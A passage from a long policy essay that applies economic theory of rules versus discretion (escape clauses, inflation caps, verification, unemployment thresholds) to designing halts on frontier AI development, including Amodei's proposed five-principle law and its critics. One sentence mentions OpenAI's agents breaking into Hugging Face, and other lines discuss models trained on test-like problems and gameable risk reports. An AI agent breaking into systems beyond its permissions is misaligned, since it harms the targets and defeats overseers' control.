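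The 2011 reform also added a general escape clause for severe downturns. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, ministers agreed to use the clause within three days of the Commission's proposal. The suspension had no fixed end date, and the EU kept it in place until the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices, although European output had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021. Like Britain's suspension of 1797, it began with an obvious emergency and continued for reasons that were easier to dispute. New rules in 2024 limited each use of the clause to a year, though ministers can renew it.

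Defence spending led to another exception in 2025. Fifteen countries got permission in July, and Germany later in the year, to exceed their limits by up to 1.5% of national income a year for four years. The threat from Russia was serious and outside their control, as the rules require. But their armies will still need funding after four years, so the exception may only postpone the dispute over the spending limits.

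### Sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council used the opposite default when it endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015. It lifted its sanctions, but they would return if any party other than Iran complained of a serious breach and the Council did not pass a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Diplomats called this snapback. Russia or China could normally have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions, but under snapback Britain, France or the United States could veto the resolution that Iran needed.

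Britain, France and Germany complained to the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was violating the 2015 nuclear deal. A resolution to keep the UN sanctions on Iran lifted won only four of the Council's fifteen votes on 19 September. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the sanctions relief by six months also won only four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

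The mechanism worked as its drafters had intended, but it did not keep Iran within the agreement. Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019. The Europeans waited six years, partly because snapback would destroy what remained of the deal, and acted seven weeks before their right to use it expired. Sanctions returned automatically, but they still depended on countries being willing to enforce them. Russia and China called their return invalid and refused to enforce them. In 2020 most of the Council had likewise ignored an American attempt at snapback, arguing that the United States had left the agreement two years before.

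The default alone does not explain the difference between France and Germany in 2003 and Iran in 2025. France and Germany had votes and powerful allies in the room, and Iran had no vote. Both cases show that somebody has to start the process, and that those who can may hesitate for years. A halt should therefore begin when a test result is published, without waiting for a member to complain.

### Terms for a joint laboratory

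Suppose five states run a joint laboratory and value the income and lead from continuing at 4, 3.5, 2.5, 2 and 1. They all see the same evidence, and each prefers to halt when the benefit of halting exceeds the value it puts on continuing. The laboratory's charter could require a vote either to start a halt or to skip one. The chance of a halt under each rule is as follows.

| Votes needed, out of five | If members must vote to halt | If members must vote to skip the halt |
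|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 90% |

With a simple majority, the default makes no difference as long as everyone votes. It matters more as the required majority grows. If the charter required four or five votes to halt, an outside rival that needs to see 75% would race. Requiring four votes to skip a halt would satisfy the rival, but the member most eager to continue would lose 0.2 in flexibility. If skipping a halt required unanimity, that member would lose 0.45, and any single member could insist on a pointless halt or demand something in return for its vote.

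The state with the most to gain from a suspension should probably have no vote on it. The case of France and Germany shows that excluding one state is not enough when two members expect to need the same favour, so the charter could also exclude any member whose models are close to the trigger. If the most eager of the five states could not vote and three of the other four had to approve the suspension, the laboratory would halt 80% of the time.

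Time limits matter because suspensions tend to outlast their causes. Under British law, the Treasury may take over interest-rate decisions from the Bank of England in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government has used this power. World Trade Organization rules let a country suspend its tariff promises to protect an industry, but it must then wait at least as long as the suspension lasted before protecting that industry again. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger found that limiting repeated use in this way can leave the negotiating governments better off on average.

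A laboratory's charter could copy both limits, requiring a larger majority for each renewal. But even a short suspension is more serious here than it was under the gold standard. Britain could undo its suspension by restoring the pound's old value, whereas a model trained during a three-month exception still exists afterwards, along with whatever its developers learned. The closest equivalent to restoring the pound might be a duty to lock the new model away and add the missed months to the next halt. Suspending only part of a halt would also be safer, for instance by letting the laboratory use an existing model for safety research while training remained stopped.

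The charter must also specify what happens if members can't agree on whether to end a halt. If work resumes by default, the leading state can restart it simply by preventing agreement until the halt expires. If the halt continues by default, a member that wants it to be permanent can block every attempt to end it. A compromise would keep the halt in place but lower the number of votes needed to end it, from all five members in the first year to four in the second and three after that. Outside rivals would then know the earliest date at which three members could restart the work, and could use it to plan whether to hold back or race ahead.

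## How much discretion the theory allows

The five members of the joint laboratory all saw the same evidence, but the state that trained a model will usually know more about it than its partners or rivals do. Economists call this private information. It strengthens the case for discretion, because a policymaker can't use what it knows if it is bound by a rule that doesn't take that information into account, but it also makes it possible for the policymaker to lie about what it knows.

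### When only the central bank sees the shock

Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, studied a central bank with a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If people will want more, the bank should supply more, and prices need not rise. But a bank that wants to create surprise inflation can supply the extra money anyway and claim that it expected people to want it. The public would see the same rise in prices after an honest forecast that turned out wrong, so even afterwards it cannot tell a justified exception from a broken promise.

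One remedy comes from the theory of cartels, whose members cannot see one another's sales and start a price war whenever the price drops too far. Wage-setters could likewise expect high inflation for a while whenever inflation passed some limit. This would discourage the central bank from cheating, but bad luck would sometimes trigger the punishment too. Canzoneri thought the best arrangement would probably be complicated, since it could depend on everything the bank had claimed in the past.

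### A cap with free choice below it

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that under fairly general conditions society should set a maximum inflation rate and let the central bank choose freely below it. The cap should be lower when the temptation to inflate is stronger relative to the importance of the bank's private information. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

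The earlier inflation example can show how this works. As before, a = w = 1 and the shocks have a variance of 4, but now only the bank sees them. Suppose they are equally likely to take any value between −h and h, where h is about 3.5. The best cap is then

[3h − √(h² + 8hk)]/4,

where k is how far above normal the bank wants output to be.

| k | Best cap on inflation | How often the bank is at the cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with discretion | Loss with zero inflation |
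|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | Never | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 41% | 1.78 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 69% | 3.70 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 91% | 6.47 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 3.5 or more | 0 | Always | Same as zero inflation | k² + 1 | (k² + 4)/2 |

At k = 2 the cap does slightly better than both discretion and the zero-inflation rule. The bank can use its freedom only in booms, when it wants inflation below the cap. It produces the same 0.5% inflation in an ordinary year as in a deep slump, so the cap prevents much of the help that discretion was supposed to provide.

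The bank needs no lower limit because it is never tempted to produce too little inflation. If it chooses low inflation, people can assume it has a good reason. Society could also let the bank exceed the cap in return for a penalty later, such as a period of worse policy, which only a bank facing a real slump would accept. But the bank in this model wants what society wants, so anything that hurts the bank later hurts society too. Athey and colleagues prove that such penalties are not worth the harm they cause as long as the probabilities of different shocks follow a fairly standard pattern. They also give examples where the pattern fails at a single point and the best arrangement depends on the past.

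Two of Athey and colleagues' other assumptions fit AI less well. The first is that each period's shock is unrelated to the last, but a developer can probably learn something about its next model from what it knows about the current one. The second is that the public never gets separate evidence of what the bank knew. Athey and colleagues cite work by Christopher Sleet in which the public does get such evidence, and if it is precise enough, the bank's treatment should depend on it. Leaked documents or embedded evaluators might provide similar evidence about a developer, and the developer's limit could then become tighter after a false claim.

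The case for any discretion depends on the policymaker knowing something that others don't. Patrick Kehoe, one of the three economists, said in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that if the Fed has no special knowledge, society can just tell it what to do. This makes it hard to defend the view that central banks know little that outsiders don't but should still have wide discretion. AI developers do have private information, such as the internal test results that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

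### A minimum for saving

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos found in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) that the same kind of rule suits a person who plans to save but will be tempted to spend. The person will learn later how urgent this year's needs are, so a fixed savings plan would be too rigid. The best rule sets a minimum amount of saving and leaves the person free to save more.

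Suppose the person has 100 to divide between spending c and saving the rest. The plan is to maximise

γ log c + log(100 − c),

where γ measures need and is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. When the time comes, however, the person gives saving only 80% of its proper weight. With average needs (γ = 1), the person should save 50 but will save only 44. The best minimum is also 44, so it affects the person only when needs are above average. In those cases γ averages 1.25, for which the right amount of saving is again 44. The minimum is too strict for the most urgent needs and too lenient for the milder ones it affects, but it is right on average. If the person gave saving half its proper weight or less, the best rule would fix saving at 50 whatever the need.

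The permitted range should also have no gaps, at least under the conditions these economists assume. If people could save 30 or 50 but nothing in between, someone who wanted to save 38 might save only 30. A treaty would create such a gap if it banned medium-sized training runs but exempted very large ones as vital to national security. Some developers would then make their runs larger.

### The latest point at which to stop

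An AI developer knows more than outsiders about its models and leans towards continuing, like the central bank that wants more inflation. Suppose development can safely go some distance beyond today's best model. This distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points on some scale of capability, and only the developer knows it. The developer wants to go 2 points past that distance. Society loses ½d² if development stops d points too early or too late.

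If the developer decides alone, the loss is always 2. If it has to stop at exactly 5, the average loss is 4.17, because the rule uses none of the developer's information. The best cap is 8, with freedom to stop sooner, and it reduces the average loss to 1.47. The best cap is lower when the bias is stronger. It would be 6 for a developer that wanted to go 4 points too far. For one that wanted to go 5 or more points too far, it would be 5 and would always bind.

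The trigger in a halt agreement should therefore set the latest point at which a developer may stop. The developer may halt earlier without justifying the decision, since a developer that leans towards continuing is unlikely to stop without a good reason.

The cap alone offers little protection when development becomes dangerous early. If development is safe only up to 3, the developer in this example continues to 5, well below the cap of 8. The example also assumes that stopping too late is no worse than stopping too early. If overshooting could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the best cap would be lower, leaving the developer less discretion.

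### When outsiders can check a claim

The cap of 8 assumes that nobody can verify what the developer says. In Halac and Yared's *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), the person who sets the limit can pay for an inspection that reveals the truth. If inspections are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The developer can do what it likes up to the threshold. To go further, it must ask for an inspection, and if its claim holds up, it may go as far as is best for society. This escape clause depends on evidence rather than a fixed penalty.

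Many real rules have this form. Germany's budget rule once allowed exceptions for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Halac and Yared note that since 2010 it has required a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both the exception and a plan to repay the extra borrowing. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar system in world trade, where governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must show that circumstances justify exceeding it.

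In the halt example, suppose an inspection adds 0.5 to society's loss. The best rule of this kind lowers the free limit from 8 to 1 and permits an exception whenever development is safe beyond 2. The average loss falls from 1.47 to 0.43, and inspections account for nearly all of the remaining loss. So verification that adds little loss can justify a much stricter trigger, because a developer whose model is safe can prove it and continue. If an inspection added more than 2, the simple cap of 8 would be better.

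Halac and Yared prove that inspecting everyone is never best, however cheap inspections are. A developer willing to stay at the lowest level is already doing almost what an inspector would require.

When inspections cost somewhat more, it can be better to inspect only middling claims and accept the boldest ones unchecked. This requires fewer inspections, but it tempts developers to exaggerate enough to avoid one. To prevent that, the regulator has to let inspected developers go further than it would like once it knows the truth. A regulator that cannot commit to this should use the threshold with an escape clause whenever inspections are worthwhile. A halt treaty seems unlikely to let the boldest claims through unchecked anyway.

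These inspections are always accurate, which no current test of an AI model is. Less reliable inspections would be less useful, as in the earlier treaty that allowed an exception to the halt.

### If the bias, the rival or the punishment is different

If a halt authority leans towards stopping, as developers may fear, the limit should apply to extending a halt rather than ending one. Officials could end a halt early without giving a reason but would need verified evidence to extend it past a fixed date. An agreement that relies on both developers and officials may therefore need to limit the discretion of each.

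Even a single policymaker may need two limits. Fujiwara, in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*, models a central bank that cannot commit when current inflation depends on the inflation people expect next. In this model, the best arrangement sets both a minimum and a maximum inflation rate, and both depend on what happened before. One-sided limits are therefore not always best. If a developer's earlier conduct affects what others expect of it, the right limit may depend on its record too.

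In the halt example, suppose a rival, state B, will hold back only if state A cannot go beyond 6. B will then not hold back under the cap of 8. A cap of 6 raises A's average loss from 1.47 to 2, so it is worthwhile only if B's restraint is worth more than 0.53 to A. A's freedom to stop earlier does not weaken B's assurance that A will stay within 6, but the escape clause does. B loses from A's lead even if inspectors prove that A's model is safe, so an exception that A's citizens would welcome might cause B to start racing.

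All these results also assume that someone can enforce the limit. Suppose the developer's loss is calculated in the same way as society's, but measured from the point where the developer would like to stop. With a cap of 8, a developer that could safely reach 10 wants to reach 12 and would gain 8 by ignoring the cap, so the punishment must be at least 8 to make every developer comply. If the harshest available punishment were only 2, developers would break the cap in 20% of cases. Raising the cap to 10 would prevent this, but society's average loss would then be 1.73, only slightly below the loss of 2 with no cap.

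### A speed limit that adapts

A cap on capability limits how far a developer can go. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the analysis of a regulator and a developer mentioned earlier, the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo consider how fast the developer should be allowed to go. In their model, people can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may be dangerous and can't be reversed, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the developer knows at least as much about it as the regulator.

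The developer also prefers more risk than society does, perhaps because it ignores some of the harm to others if the technology is bad or gets an outsized share of the gains if it is good. The regulator can enforce a hard limit but does not know what the developer has learned or exactly how much risk it prefers.

The best policy is for the regulator to work out how fast it would proceed using only its own information and set that as the speed limit. The regulator revises the limit as it learns more, and the developer may always go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove, within their assumptions, that no other policy guarantees society a better outcome when the developer's knowledge and appetite for risk could be anything.

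A small example shows why the developer's freedom to go slower does no harm. Suppose society gains 1 from another step in scaling up if the technology is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Society should take the step only if the chance that the technology is bad is below one-half. The developer gains 2 or loses 1, so it continues until that chance reaches two-thirds. If it stops voluntarily, the chance is at least two-thirds, so society would want to stop too. The full proof also covers a developer that slows down to wait for more information.

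*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, reached a related result for the case where learning comes only from scaling up. In that case, a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota gives the best guarantee. When the regulator also learns, a quota that changes with the regulator's beliefs gives the best guarantee.

If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and is time-consistent. In this paper, a policy is time-consistent if the regulator never finds a replacement that would do at least as well against every developer it still thinks possible and better against some. A policy that rewarded the developer for scaling up would not be time-consistent, because the regulator could drop the reward partway through and make the developer more willing to stop.

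This doesn't contradict Kydland and Prescott. The regulator in the model wants what society wants, and nobody has relied on its promises by building houses on a flood plain or holding back their own training. With a rival state, however, the regulator might be tempted to raise the limit once the rival had fallen behind. A government could reassure the rival by publishing maximum speeds for each year, which it could later lower but not raise. It would then have to go too slowly if the evidence showed less danger than expected.

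Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to a technology that people can make safer over time, as long as doing so gets no easier at larger scales. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

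## Constrained discretion in practice: inflation targets, published thresholds and a proposed AI law

Many central banks choose freely within published limits. New Zealand announced an inflation target in 1990, Canada followed in 1991 and Britain in 1992, and dozens of countries have since done the same. The government or the central bank publishes a target, such as 2%. The bank sets interest rates as it sees fit to reach the target, usually over a year or two, and has to explain when it misses. Bernanke and Mishkin (1997), in *Inflation Targeting*, argued that this was constrained discretion rather than an "ironclad policy rule" of Friedman's kind.

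In Britain, if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank will do about it and how long that will take. The first letter came in 2007. Governors have written many since, including several in 2022, when inflation reached 11.1%, and none has lost the job as a result. New Zealand's law went further and allowed dismissal. When inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s, however, the governor stayed, and the government soon widened the range.

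### Whether the targets worked

Inflation fell in nearly every country that adopted a target, but it was falling elsewhere too. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets with thirteen that had not. The seven improved more, but they had started with higher inflation, and countries with unusually high inflation tend to improve whatever they do. After allowing for the starting point, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit from targeting. Mishkin himself, with Klaus Schmidt-Hebbel, found that countries with targets did better than before but no better than the most successful countries without them.

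Results for poorer countries are more favourable to inflation targeting. Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles applied Ball and Sheridan's method to 36 emerging economies and found that those with targets had reduced inflation by more, even after allowing for their initial inflation rates. Perhaps a target helps most where people had little reason to trust the central bank.

If people believe an inflation target, lowering inflation should also require a smaller loss of output. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) calls the practical effect "not so clear". Bernanke, Mishkin and two colleagues studied the early adopters of inflation targets and found that lowering inflation reduced output by about as much as it had before. People started to believe the targets only after the central banks had met them for a while.

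There is better evidence that a target steadies expectations once people believe it. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson used bond prices to infer what investors expected inflation to be many years ahead. In the United States, which then had no official target, these expectations moved with each piece of economic news. They did in Britain too until the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, after which they hardly moved. So the target seems to have needed an independent central bank to steady expectations.

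Ball and Sheridan's warning applies to AI too. A developer that publishes a pause policy after a bad incident will probably have fewer incidents for a while, whether or not the policy has any effect.

### Two unemployment thresholds

A published threshold is the closest monetary equivalent of a capability trigger because it specifies when the central bank might act, whereas an inflation target specifies what the bank wants to achieve. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England each tried an unemployment threshold after the financial crisis, and in both cases unemployment reached it much sooner than officials had forecast.

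In December 2012, after four years of holding its interest rate near zero, the Fed promised to keep the rate there "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5%. The promise applied only while the Fed expected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and long-term inflation expectations remained steady. Unemployment was 7.7%, and most Fed officials forecast between 6.8% and 7.3% for the end of 2014 and between 6.0% and 6.6% a year later, so the threshold looked about two and a half years away. Markets hardly moved because the Fed had already said it expected low rates until mid-2015.

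Unemployment fell to 6.7% within a year, partly because people had stopped looking for work. Suppose that 60 people have jobs and 5 are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 5/65, or 7.7%. If one of the five stops looking, the rate falls to 4/64, or 6.25%, which is below the threshold even though nobody has been hired.

In December 2013 the Fed said that it would probably keep rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014 it dropped the threshold and promised to consider a wide range of information. One member of its policy committee, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording, partly because he thought it would make policy harder to predict. The yield on two-year government bonds rose by nearly a tenth of a percentage point that day, though investors were probably reacting more to a remark by the new chair, Janet Yellen, that rates might rise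 about six months after the Fed stopped buying bonds. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in April, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

In June 2013 Bernanke, who chaired the Fed until early 2014, also said unemployment would probably be around 7% when the Fed finished its bond purchases, which he expected to happen in mid-2014. Unemployment reached 7% in November 2013, before the Fed had started to reduce its purchases.

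The Bank of England's threshold lasted an even shorter time. In August 2013, under its new governor, Mark Carney, the Bank said that it would not consider raising its rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%. It made exceptions for high forecast inflation, rising inflation expectations and a threat to financial stability. Unemployment was 7.8%, and the Bank expected it to stay above 7% until about mid-2016, but investors doubted this forecast. The pound ended the day higher and government bond yields rose over the next month, whereas a promise of low rates would normally lower both.

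The unemployment rate published in January 2014 was 7.1%. British firms had hired far more people than the Bank expected, while output per worker had stagnated. On 12 February the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader judgement about how much spare capacity the economy had, and the pound rose again. Unemployment fell below 7% in the three months to February. The Bank did not change rates until August 2016, when it cut them, and did not raise them until November 2017.

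### When the number comes early

Both central banks kept their promises. Each had said only that it would not raise rates *before* unemployment fell to a certain level, and both insisted the number was not a trigger. Both were also probably right to keep rates low afterwards, because they had used unemployment to judge how much room the economy had to grow, which is harder to measure, and it turned out to be a poor guide. But anyone who had planned on a rise when unemployment reached 6.5% in the United States or 7% in Britain would have been wrong by more than a year and a half in the first case and more than three years in the second.

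A model could set off a trigger for halting AI development early for similar reasons, for example if its training had included problems very similar to those on the test. Its developer would then say, perhaps correctly, that the score no longer measured what people had thought it did.

If drafters expected a model to meet the trigger in three years and one meets it in eight months, they underestimated how fast AI was improving, and safety researchers have had less time to prepare than planned. A charter could therefore publish the forecast next to the trigger and prescribe a longer halt if a model meets the trigger early. It should also state whether meeting the trigger stops the work or only starts a discussion, because the two central banks meant their thresholds to start a discussion and many people thought they would lead automatically to action.

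### An average over no fixed period

In August 2020, after inflation had been below 2% for most of the previous decade, the Fed changed its target to inflation that averages 2% over time. This meant letting inflation run moderately above 2% for a while after a shortfall, which resembles Krugman's advice to Japan.

The Fed did not define the period over which it would average inflation. Suppose inflation has been 1.5% for five years. It would have to be 2.5% for the next five years to average 2% over ten, or 4.5% next year to average 2% over six. Either policy would be consistent with the announcement, so the public could not tell whether the Fed was keeping to its strategy.

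The following month the Fed also promised to keep rates near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. Its officials forecast inflation of 1.7% in 2021 and did not expect it to reach 2% until 2023. Inflation passed 2% in March 2021 and was close to 6% by the end of the year, but the Fed waited until March 2022 to raise rates. Critics blame the promise for part of the delay. Central banks that had made no such promise were also slow, and inflation rose higher in Britain and the euro area, so the strategy can hardly have been the main cause.

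In August 2025 the Fed dropped the averaging strategy and returned to an ordinary 2% target. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said the planned moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that came was neither planned nor moderate. The strategy had been designed for the conditions of the decade before its adoption, much as a trigger for AI would reflect the models its drafters had already seen.

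### Review without published criteria

In June 2026 an executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which AI developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objected that the White House intended to keep this framework secret. Central banks, by contrast, announced their numerical targets. The government had meanwhile used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, without publishing criteria for such decisions. De Mooy noted that the government has long published which encryption or hardware needs an export licence while keeping its assessment methods classified. Under a similar system for AI, developers would know when to expect a review without learning how to pass it.

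### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed something closer to constrained discretion. Its five-part outline describes a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the outline fully enough to distinguish what the law would fix from what it would leave open.

| Principle | Fixed by the law | Left to judgement |
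|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally | Whether the report is good enough |
| Testing and audits | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders | Which risks are unacceptable, and whether to block the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | What to investigate |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors | What counts as much stronger, and whether to lengthen the wait |
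| Pacing | No training or release above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety | The levels themselves, and what counts as a match |

The fourth principle is the most binding. The wait would start without anyone having to decide that a model was dangerous, and a qualified agency could increase it "substantially". Like the minimum for saving, it leaves developers free to do more than the rule requires. Safety work with the new model could continue during the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a much shorter trial of the same idea.

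The second principle has the opposite default, under which work would continue unless a regulator blocked a release, a training run or internal use. The fifth could become a true capability trigger, and Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. His September essay had described a version in which a developer whose model reached a checkpoint would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*). But Amodei suggests no values for the trigger levels. A qualified agency would set them, and until it does, the principle is like an inflation target without a number.

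A duty to explain would be easy to add. The agency could publish its reasons each time it lengthened a wait, and each time it let one expire on a model much stronger than the last. Otherwise, an agency under political pressure could let every wait expire without making a decision that anyone could criticise.

Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be sued if it had failed to take reasonable care. Courts could therefore penalise bad judgement within the federal law's limits, at least when someone is left who can sue.

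### How much a wait would slow things down

A simple model gives an idea of the effect of the fourth principle. Suppose AI capability C grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the newest model that researchers may use, which is D months old. Then

dC/dt = r × C(t − D).

If growth is steady at rate g, so that C = e^(gt), this becomes

g = r × e^(−gD),

and capability doubles every (ln 2)/g months. The starting speeds below are invented.

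| Doubling time with no wait | With a 2-month wait | With a 3-month wait | With a 6-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.2 months | 5.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 1 month | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 3.4 months |

A three-month wait makes the slower process take about 44% longer and more than doubles the time the faster one takes. So the rule has the most effect when AI is improving itself quickly, which is when Amodei wants it to. It still permits exponential growth in every case, and it would not apply to progress that comes from people or older models.

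The law should also define a much stronger model by comparison with the most recent model to complete its wait. If it compared each model with the one before it and set the threshold at 25% better, a developer could build a series of models that were each 20% better than the last. Four such steps would double capability without triggering a wait.

### Objections from those who want a stricter halt

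Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). The table supports him in one respect. If a process's doubling time would shrink from four months to one without waits, it would still shrink from 5.7 months to 2.4 with a three-month wait.

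Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that developers are six model generations away from a model they could no longer stop. Waiting 14 days per generation would then delay that model by 84 days, while the wait under the proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months, or less if older models kept the research going. Häggström's main complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do.

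Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticised schemes in which a developer must convince auditors that its model is safe. Amodei's second and fifth principles would work roughly this way. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while facing heavy pressure to approve. Developers might continue as before, but with official approval. Favouritism would be hard to detect, because two companies could get different verdicts for reasons unrelated to safety. Blocking dangerous models also wouldn't stop thieves from stealing the methods for building them.

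Westover's preferred stopgap is a longer version of the fourth principle. Companies could not use any model made in the previous six months for AI research, and the government might also limit the computing power they use for this research. Enforcing this requires checking a model's age, which is much easier than checking its safety.

Mowshowitz supported most of the outline but doubted that it would constrain an unwilling company. He wrote on thezvi that he did not know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. He accused Anthropic of having already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it used in practice.

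Charlie Bullock of LawAI also liked the essay but did not believe Anthropic would act on it. According to him, the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

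A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause could therefore end before anyone had made AI safer, or last for many years.

### Objections from those who want no halt

David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, attacked proposals of this sort months before the essay. In August he called a regulator that tested models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that it would cause long delays, hand victory to China and serve the biggest companies (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Mandatory tests could create a queue, but a wait of fixed length would not, because it ends on a known date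 unless the agency extends it.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a column on the September essay, argued that new models should not become an excuse for more government control. It recalled that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. The GPT-2 example is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it is a weaker basis for forecasting the risks of later models, because GPT-2 was not capable of breaking into computers.

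*AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, raises a problem of scope. Hanson estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so what costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. A regulator trying to control a given level of capability would soon have to supervise many firms and countries, and perhaps most software. Confining the law to the frontier, as Amodei does, avoids this only as long as the leaders keep moving ahead. If the law holds them back, others catch up and the regulator has to cover those too. Hanson also expects a "pause" to last as long as regulators say they are worried, and there may be no limit on the agency's power to extend the 60 to 90 days.

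Other sceptics would accept some regulation but doubt that anyone can define its terms. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asked whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software. Amodei's proposed waiting period largely avoids this question because it would bar the new model from all research on future capabilities, but it still requires a measure of how much stronger the model is. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an earlier federal framework and found no agreed way to evaluate self-improvement, loss of control or even the ability to help with cyberattacks. The framework left a federal agency to develop the methods later with the companies it would evaluate.

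President Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, could also veto a law of this kind. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Wiblin thinks narrower measures could attract enough Republicans. One would require companies to protect their models from theft by foreign governments before training more powerful ones. A company that failed to do so would have to halt training until it fixed its security.

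## Making a halt believable to rival states

Even if Congress passed a law that could halt AI training, a rival state would have to guess whether the law would survive once it became a burden to the United States. Congress can repeal its own laws, and the rival could not stop it from doing so. Because the rival will not trust the American government's promise, it has to work out how much the United States would lose by breaking it.

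### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a threat or promise to another state believable. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making the promise so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it can't recover, such as by moving troops to a border. This spending doesn't make a later retreat less tempting, but a government that cared little about the matter would not have spent the money.

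In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by sinking costs or by tying their hands. They do better on average by tying their hands, although disputes are then more likely to end in war because leaders find it harder to back down. A state that scrapped a data centre to show it was serious about a halt would be sinking costs. If it handed over assets it would lose by resuming training, it would be tying its hands.

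### Treaties that bind and treaties that select

Governments usually commit themselves by treaty, but it is hard to tell whether treaties constrain them. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides a test. Under Article VIII, a country promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current business, and not to keep several exchange rates at once. Members could put off this promise for decades, which allows a comparison between those that had made it and those that had not. After allowing for economic conditions, Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that governments that had made the promise were less likely to restrict payments. They also complied more when other countries in their region did. She thought concern for their reputation in the markets mattered more than pressure from the IMF.

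Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the states that sign treaties may be the ones that would have complied anyway. The IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before they signed, and a government that already meant to keep payments free gave up little by promising to do so. Once von Stein allowed for such differences, including ones that researchers cannot observe, she found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered the same year by comparing signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. Their method cannot rule out the unobserved differences that von Stein tried to account for.

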